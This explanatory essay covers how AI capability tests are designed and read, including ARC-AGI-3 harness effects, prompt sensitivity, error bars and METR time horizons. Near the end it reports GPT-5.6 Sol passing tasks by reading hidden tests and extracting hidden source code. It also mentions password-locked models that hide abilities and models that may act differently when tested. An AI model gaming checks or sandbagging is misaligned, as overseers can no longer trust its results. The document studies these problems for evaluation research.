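Testers can cut off internet access, but an answer may be inside the test environment. In a bug-fixing task, for example, the software's version history may include the later fix. Testers therefore also need to remove such files and read the record of what the agent did. Angulo and colleagues point out that a benchmark's designer cannot guarantee any of this in advance, because it depends on what the model did in each run. If the test is of web search, testers cannot cut off the internet and have to rely on recent questions, blocked sites and the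 agent's records.

### Claude Opus 5 and two sets of puzzle games

Training towards a format is the hardest case to detect, because there is no leaked item to find. A 2026 dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and an OpenAI model has since scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The organisers credited Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning.

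Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that the model scored 43.4, a far smaller gain over Opus 4.8 than it had made on ARC-AGI-3. It statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, although the Fable models had scored only about 20% on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

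Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre. Anthropic could have done this, since it developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, but it has not explained the gain, and no one can tell from Witness what data it used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, objected that one bad game may be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, although it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less.

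Unequal gains are weak evidence of genre training, even though genre training would produce them. A one-point gain does not represent the same improvement on both benchmarks, and a general improvement in reasoning could make more games solvable in one set than in the other. Because Witness is private, outsiders also cannot check how similar its games are to those in ARC-AGI-3.

A more informative experiment would vary the format and the rules separately. The tester would write some games with familiar rules and some with unfamiliar ones, present each game in the ARC-AGI-3 format and in a new format, and compare Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 on all four sets. If Opus 5 had mainly learned the format, its advantage would shrink in the new format whatever the rules. If it had mainly learned common game mechanics, its advantage would shrink on the games with unfamiliar rules. If its reasoning had improved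 generally, its advantage should appear in all four sets.

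## How prompts and surrounding software change the result

The conditions of a test can make a system look less capable than it is. In September 2026, an OpenAI model scored 62.7% on a private set of puzzle games with one harness (the software surrounding the model) and 99.9% on the same set with another. Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models existed, when they studied what babies know about hidden objects.

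### Babies who do not search

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget showed babies a toy and then covered it with a cloth. Babies younger than about eight months did not lift the cloth, although they could already grasp things. Piaget concluded that for a baby of that age, an object out of sight no longer exists.

But a baby could have the competence, meaning that it represents the hidden object, and still fail in performance, because it also has to pull the cloth away and reach again without losing track of the goal.

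In *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* (1985), Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested babies without requiring them to search for a hidden object. The babies watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path, and the screen hid the box as it rose. Sometimes the screen stopped where the box should have blocked it, and sometimes it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already lost interest in that movement.

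Looking times have rival explanations too. In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues showed the screen to babies who had not watched it beforehand. These babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way, perhaps because it contained more movement. A 1986 experiment by Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts gives Piaget's critics better support. They showed five-month-olds an object and then turned off the lights. In the dark, the babies reached more often towards the side where the object had been. With no cloth to remove, they needed only to remember the object and reach.

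If babies know about a hidden object and fail to retrieve it only because they can't coordinate a search, a transparent cover should give them as much trouble as an opaque one. Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested this in 1997 with seven-month-olds who had learned to pull a towel to bring a toy within reach. The babies pulled the towel to get the toy more often when they could see it through a transparent screen than when an opaque one hid it. The action was the same in both cases, so clumsiness cannot explain the difference. Munakata's group proposed that a baby's memory of a hidden object gets stronger gradually, and that a weak memory may be enough to affect looking but not to guide a search.

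Testers need a control to show that a failure came from a demand unrelated to the capability being tested, just as they need one to show that a success came from the capability. The control for a failure removes the suspected demand and leaves the rest of the task unchanged.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank carried out this kind of comparison on language models in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024). One of their tasks tested grammar. A tester can ask the model which sentence is better English, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" or "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". To answer, the model must understand the question, compare the two quoted sentences and reply in the right form.

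A tester can also skip the question and calculate the probability the model assigns to each sentence. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Small models often answered the question incorrectly for pairs that they passed by this measure. The gap between the two methods was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Hu and Frank found similar gaps on other tasks, such as between producing the answer to an analogy and choosing it from given answers.

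Testing models only by asking them questions would overestimate how much more grammar larger models know, because larger models are also better at answering questions. Comparing what a six-month-old and a toddler know by how well they search has the same flaw, because toddlers are also better at searching.

The probabilities show that the model's predictions follow the rule of grammar, but it would have to answer correctly to show that it can judge a sentence on request. An employer who wants a proofreader needs that ability. For a researcher who wants to know what a model has learned about English, the wrong answer is misleading.

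### Measuring sensitivity to the prompt

A tester can lay out the same question in many ways. The label before the answer might be "Answer:" or "ANSWER", and the options might have letters or numbers. These choices should not affect the answers of a system that can do the task.

To measure how much the prompt format matters, the tester writes several equivalent formats, runs the same items in each, and reports the *spread*, the difference between the best and worst scores. If five formats give 52%, 68%, 71%, 74% and 75%, for example, the spread is 23 points and the median is 71%. A tester who tried only one format could have reported any of these scores.

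Some of the spread comes from chance. If each of the five scores came from a fresh sample of 100 items, and the true success rate was always 70%, the best and worst scores would still typically differ by about 11 points. Using the same items in every format reduces this noise, and repeating one format several times shows how much remains. A tester comparing two models should check whether one wins in most formats, since a three-point lead in a single format means little when each model's scores vary by ten points across formats.

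In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues ran this test on 53 tasks, with ten formats per task. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from that year. That figure is an extreme case from a model that is now very old, though it is often quoted as if it were typical.

Some of the variation in scores between prompts can come from how the answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), by Andong Hua and colleagues, reports that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts arose because scoring software rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. When another language model judged the answers by meaning, scores varied much less between prompts. However, GPT-5.2 scored lower on ARC puzzles when symbols replaced digits, which suggests that format still affects newer models.

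A model's performance on single questions depends mainly on how the prompt is worded. On tasks that take hundreds of turns, it also depends on what information the harness carries over from earlier turns. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the interactive successor to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes 135 turn-based games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It explains how to submit a move but not the rules or what counts as winning, so the model has to work these out by experimenting.

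The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it has to send to the companies' servers, and keeps another 55 fully private for a contest. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the others, so scores on different sets are not comparable.

About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two people completed. It describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, which is true of people as a group, but the typical person does worse. In the public-game figures from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another, BP35.

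The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person. At launch, the score for each completed level was

min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

If the human figure for a level is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 25% on that level. If it takes 10 or fewer, it scores 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so longer reasoning before a move isn't penalised. Later levels carry more weight: in a game with five levels, they count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score. A model that completes only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as the human figure on each, scores 25% of 6/15, or 10%.

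The human figure originally came from the second-best player on each level. In April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), it became the median player's figure, and the maximum score for a level rose to 115%, though a whole game still cannot score more than 100%. The change was meant to reduce the effect of luck and raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

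When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%. ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, so under the revised rule, a model that finished every level just within that limit would still score about 4%. The models therefore weren't just playing inefficiently, but finished almost none of the levels that carried much weight.

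### What the harness threw away

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize researchers reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why the two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. OpenAI then did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%, and found that much of its confusion came from the harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. Suppose the model worked out on one turn that a red block moves only when a blue one is beside it. On the next turn it could see its previous move and any brief note in its reply, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model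 eventually lost its early moves too.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which summarises old parts of a conversation to save space. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Both settings changed at once, so this comparison does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

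OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. It used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra keep its private reasoning and compact long conversations.

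| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the adapter. With the Standard harness, the score rose steeply as effort increased, except that Astra scored higher with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it thinks privately, writes down little and loses the rest. ARC Prize does not explain the reversal, but reading the replies at the two settings would be a simple way to check.

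The best adapter run also cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

### Comparing scores from different harnesses

Many readers saw Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

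In July, The Decoder's article *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared scores from different sets of games. The 38.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came from the harder semi-private ones. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so its 8-point lead over Opus 5 could have come from the easier games.

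By December 2026, several models were close to the maximum when they used their developers' settings. Faisal reports both kinds of score for two of them, and a Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the harness. The same column lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to its adapter score, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, its Standard score, so it mixes results from different test conditions. If Fable's 97.72% also came from the adapter, the order of the top two models depends on the harness, because Fable leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

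### Should every model get the same harness?

ARC Prize argues that a common harness makes models' scores comparable. If each company chose its own software, a higher score might reflect better engineering around the model. ARC Prize also argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to win these games without special help, as its human testers did on their first visit.

The comparison with people supports the other side at least as well. People taking the test remember what they were thinking two moves ago, while the Standard harness erases the models' earlier reasoning between turns. Unlike people, the models had written notes, but writing notes for a reader who has forgotten everything is a different skill from playing the game. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its products, so the Standard harness tests them in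 a condition they rarely encounter.

Identical software can also disadvantage one model more than another. GPT-6.2 Astra gained about 30 points from the adapter, while Gemini 4 Argon gained about 48. The Standard scores are still a fair comparison of a narrower capability, which is learning a game while deciding what to write down for later. That comparison is useful to a buyer whose own software discards reasoning.

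The adapter scores are better evidence of whether a model can learn the games at all. If a model wins under its usual settings, it has shown that it can win under those settings, even if it scores lower under others. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and says that the high ones do not show that Astra is generally intelligent.

François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, objects to harnesses that were made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepts general settings that were not developed for the benchmark and that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies could create a parity problem.

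The software around a model can produce a high score by itself. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of human players, with no contribution from the model. Less extreme software can also account for much of a score. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest, which did not use a language model, scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture.

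### A custom harness on two games

ARC Prize's evidence against custom harnesses is weaker than it first seems. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model write code to search the record of its earlier moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without it on both a variant of the game TR87 and another game, BP35. The harness raised its score on the TR87 variant to 97.1% but left its BP35 score at 0%. The Decoder describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, and *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones.

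But the researchers had built their harness around three other games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and according to the same technical report they did not have access to the rest of the public set at the time. So TR87 was apparently new to them too. If so, the harness did help on a game they had not designed it for. BP35 may just be harder, since 2 of 14 people completed it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

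The technical report also takes the 97.1% as proof that neither the picture format nor the interface was holding models back. The result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids, but it doesn't rule out a problem with memory, because searching past moves is a way of supplying the memory that OpenAI later found to be missing.

Custom systems have since done well on games their builders never saw. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Contest entries play the fully private games, so the winning system could not have relied on memorised solutions. It may still depend on strategies that work only in games of this format, a possibility Chollet's line is meant to exclude.

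Two controls would help separate the model's contribution from the software's. One is to run a much weaker model in the same harness. If the score barely changes, the software accounts for most of it. The other is to use the harness on a task with a different format, where strategies specific to ARC-AGI-3 would be useless but a better memory should still help.

### What a failure supports

In March 2026, a score below 1% supported the claim that a model could not win these games in that harness. Many people concluded more broadly that models could not adapt to unfamiliar tasks. To support that conclusion, the tester would have needed to show that a model that could adapt would probably have passed.

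Elicitation lowers P(fail | capability), the term in the likelihood ratio for how often a capable model fails the test. Suppose each prompt a tester tries has a 50% chance of drawing out a capability that the model has. If the prompts succeed or fail independently, a capable model fails on all five only about 3% of the time when five are tried. But if all five run in a harness that discards reasoning, they may all fail for the same reason, and the fifth failure then adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Changing the parts of the test that could make every prompt fail, such as the harness, is more useful than rewording the question again.

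How much a failure supports therefore depends on what the tester has tried:

| What the tester has tried | What a failure then supports |
|---|---|
| One prompt, once | The model failed on that occasion |
| Several equivalent prompts, several runs each | The model does not do the task reliably in this harness |
| The developer's recommended settings as well | The model does not do the task reliably in normal use |
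| Tools, worked examples and further training on a few solutions as well | The model probably lacks the capability for tasks of this kind |

The last row includes training because some capabilities do not appear under any ordinary prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the stronger ability was there. Further training on a few good solutions, without the password, often restored it fully. A few examples could hardly teach a difficult skill from nothing, so quick improvement suggests that the skill was already present. If the training used thousands of examples, a tester could not tell whether it had revealed the ability or created it.

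A tester who stops earlier can still publish a useful result by stating the conditions. "GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games in a harness that discarded its reasoning" would have remained true whatever later harnesses achieved. The tester can also read a sample of the records before publishing, which takes little time. OpenAI found the fault, which more runs would not have revealed, by checking what the model could see on each turn.

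Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. A model might take more care, give the answer it associates with a well-known test, or hold back an ability if training has given it a reason to. Leaving the test's name out of the prompt does not always prevent recognition. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2 with a prompt that mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours, the model's reasoning still used the benchmark's colour code, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. This shows familiarity with the format, but it does not show that the model changed its behaviour. To check for a change, a tester can present the same task once in a form that resembles a test and once in a form that resembles ordinary work, and compare the results. If they differ, the test score describes the model's behaviour in tests, and the tester needs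 separate evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

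## From scores to a claim about a capability

Even when the settings suit the model, a test usually produces a single number. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0%.

A score describes how a model performed on one set of tasks. A claim about a capability would be something like "with these settings, the model completes at least 80% of command-line tasks that take a skilled person up to an hour, without exploiting the scoring software". To get from the score to the claim, a tester needs to know how far off the score could be, how hard the tasks were, how the model reached its answers and what counted as completing a task.

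### How precise is 88%?

Suppose a model gets 88 of 100 items right. A different 100 items of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and the *standard error* measures the typical size of that variation. For a proportion p of n independent items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) = 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which here means from about 82% to 94%.

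The formula assumes that the items are independent, but designers often produce many items from one template or ask several questions about one passage. A model that misreads a template will tend to fail most of its versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction that, for groups of equal size m, multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation between scores on two items from the same group. If the 100 items come from 20 templates with five versions each, and r is 0.5, the standard error rises to 5.6 points and the interval widens to 77–99%. The test is then only as informative as one with 33 independent items. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

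Detecting a small difference between models takes a very large test. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had each attempted every task once, distinguishing a gap of 0.8 points from chance would take over 12,000 independent tasks. Miller recommends comparing two models task by task, because models tend to do badly on the same tasks. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, this method would need about 6,000 tasks.

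A language model can also answer the same item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. More runs reduce this variation, but not the variation that comes from the tester's choice of items. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items. With 100 such items, the standard error is 5.0 points after one run and 3.5 after four, and it cannot fall below 2.9 however many runs are added. If the 400 answers from four runs came instead from 400 different items, the standard error would be 2.5.

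Some testers avoid variation between runs by making the model always choose its most probable word. Miller advises against this. An item that the model used to get right 60% of the time may now be right every time, and one at 40% may always be wrong, so the differences between items grow. In the same example, the standard error returns to 5.0 points. The model is also no longer running under its normal settings.

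On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right, its score is p = k + (1 − k)g, and so

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

After correction for guessing, a score of 88% corresponds to knowing 84% of the answers with four options and 76% with two. The correction also enlarges the standard error, from 3.2 to 4.3 points with four options. It assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can always rule out two of the four options but knows nothing more would score 50%, and the formula would wrongly imply that it knows a third of the answers. The formula also doesn't detect a bias towards one answer, like the one that may have given LLaMA2-70B its near-perfect score on faux pas stories.

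### How hard were the items?

A precise score of 88% on easy items still reveals little about harder ones. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, separates the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the item. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When θ and b are equal, the probability of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply that probability falls as items get harder. The table gives the probabilities for two systems when a = 1.

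| Item difficulty (b) | System A (θ = 2) | System B (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 88% |
| 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% |

Both systems score 88%, A on items of difficulty 0 and B on easier items of difficulty −2. But A is far more able, and would score higher than B on the same items.

A system with an ability of 2 fails half the items of difficulty 2, so its ability score is not the difficulty it can solve reliably. When a = 1, it solves 90% of items whose difficulty is about 2.2 units below its ability. When a = 3, the difficulty has to be only about 0.7 units below.

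Testers normally estimate a test-taker's ability, θ, and an item's difficulty, b, together from the results of many test-takers on the same items. This works well for schoolchildren, but the population of AI systems changes every few months, and adding new systems can change the estimates for earlier ones. A new item also has no value of b until somebody has tried it, so the method cannot predict success on new items. And a single θ treats ability as one quantity, although a system can fail an item for several unrelated reasons.

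### Inferring a profile of abilities

An agent in a simulated arena may fail to fetch a reward from behind a wall because it doesn't represent hidden objects, forgets where the reward was, or cannot get there. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) separates such causes by comparing an agent's performance on tasks that make different demands.

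Suppose an agent reaches visible rewards 90% of the time and rewards hidden in the same places 18% of the time. If reaching a hidden reward requires both navigating and keeping track of the object, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other, then 0.9 × q = 0.18, where q is the chance that the agent keeps track of the object. This gives q = 0.2. Hiding rewards for different lengths of time can then help to distinguish a poor memory from a lack of object permanence.

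Burden and colleagues do this for many abilities at once. They specify how each feature of a task, such as the distance to the reward, affects the chance of success at each level of ability. A program then calculates which levels fit the agent's whole record and how uncertain each estimate is. They applied the method to 68 entrants in a competition, using 69 of its tasks. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, these estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than the agents' average scores did.

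They also ran a blind check, in which one team simulated 30 agents with known abilities and another team tried to infer them. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent, but it missed the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with strategies such as going to where they had last seen the reward. The statistical model didn't include such strategies, so inferring a profile doesn't remove the need for control conditions.

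*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to rate test items for language models before anyone has attempted them. It uses 18 scales of demand, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, five cover knowledge, and the other two cover unfamiliarity and volume. Volume has its own scale because ten easy sums scored as one item are harder than one sum but require no better arithmetic. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale. A false-belief story, for example, might get 4 for reasoning about minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

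A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on items that demand no more than that level on any other scale. For example, on four scales, a model with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low. Rating the demands of items also helps to check construct validity. Civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning turned out to make considerable demands on most of the other abilities too.

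To test whether the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of 15 models. Each classifier learned from the demand ratings and the model's past results to predict which items the model would get right. They measured its predictions by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Predicting from a model's average score always gives 0.5, because every item receives the same prediction. They compared the classifiers with a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question.

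| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| The item, but it had seen others from the same task | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings are most useful on unfamiliar material, where prediction is hardest. But predictions are still less accurate there, and for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. The classifier did not use the ability profiles, so these results show only that the demand ratings are useful.

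Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the same project, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o's 0.88 is an AUROC on familiar tasks, not a percentage of correct predictions. Its AUROC on new tasks is 0.85.

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues combined the two methods in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They had language models rate 19,535 benchmark items, then used Burden's approach to infer six AI systems' levels on eight abilities. They also asked 410 employees to choose the abilities that mattered most for their main work activities and divide 100 points among those abilities. The researchers weighted each system's abilities by these points to score its suitability for each of 18 activities, such as checking, researching and building rapport. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest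 on all 18, partly because of its large lead in planning.

Nobody has yet checked these scores against actual work. The main validation used 20 simulated agents, whose true and inferred abilities had an average correlation of 0.84. The researchers generated the agents' answers with the same assumptions they used to infer the abilities, so the correlation shows that the calculation works if the assumptions hold. One assumption is that a system's weakest relevant ability largely determines whether it succeeds. The employees rated how important an ability is, not how much of it the work requires, so a suitability score can rank systems but cannot give a probability of success. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot.

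The report also describes planning as a general weakness of current systems and factual memory as a strength. That conclusion is less secure than the ranking of systems on a single ability, because a level-4 demand on one ability may not be as hard as a level-4 demand on another. The systems' average accuracy was 59.0% on items that needed factual memory and 57.3% on items that needed planning, and most items needed both. The large gap between the inferred abilities, 5.59 for factual memory and 1.99 for planning, therefore depends heavily on the rating scales and the statistical model.

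### What the errors reveal

As in the experiments on transitive inference, the pattern of a system's errors can indicate which strategy it used. The tester has to decide in advance which errors each strategy would produce, as with a likelihood ratio.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived such predictions from how language models learn. A model trained to predict the next word should favour probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One task was to decode a cipher by moving every letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. A system that decodes letter by letter should do equally well on likely and unlikely messages, and its errors should be misspelled words. A system that relies on what people usually write should do worse on unlikely messages and replace them with fluent but wrong sentences.

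GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. In one case, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A small decoding mistake could not produce this answer. When asked to count 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30, which appears more often in text.

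GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. Averaging the scores for common and rare versions would have hidden this difference. But on the cipher task, GPT-4 did decode some improbable messages, so it wasn't only guessing likely sentences. Its errors there fit a system that can partly decode the cipher and fills the gaps with probable text.

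McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare versions of tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. The length of the model's reasoning can also show a difference in difficulty that accuracy does not, since the model solved some rare versions just as often as the common ones but wrote more reasoning for them. For example, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when using second letters, but needed far more text for the second task.

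More recent work suggests that reasoning removes some of these weaknesses but not all. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. The experiment used only five items and did not vary how probable the answers were. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 wrote more and scored lower when short programs appeared in an unconventional form, and its score stayed lower even when it was allowed to write more.

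A large drop in scores on unusual items is only a starting point for analysing errors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and suggests that the wording of the counterintuitive exercises triggers shortcuts. If so, the wrong answers should cluster on the ones the shortcut gives, whereas they should be more scattered if the problems are just harder.

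Errors that resemble people's are also hard to interpret. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models a test of everyday causal reasoning. Across categories of question, one model's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89. This may be because the model and the people reason alike, or because some categories are hard for any method.

A wrong answer can be evidence of partial success. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructed the rules behind people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. Many of these rules were simplified versions of the right rule or carried out only some of its steps. All-or-nothing scoring gives these answers the same score as random grids.

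### What counts as a pass

All these calculations assume that the tester knows which answers to count as correct. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the choice of which answers to count affected the result more than anything else.

METR gives AI agents software tasks and estimates their *50% time horizon*. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the agent can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It is like θ in the item-response model, with difficulty measured by human working time.

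GPT-5.6 Sol often passed tasks without solving them as intended. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests its work would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

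| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An example shows how the rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two properly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester drops those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rule gives a rate above 50%, which would put the time horizon beyond the length of these tasks.

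Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the work within the rules, which is what an employer would usually want to know. It can understate what the model is able to do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without one. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets its work accepted. That capability matters for security, but it is different from the ability to write the software.

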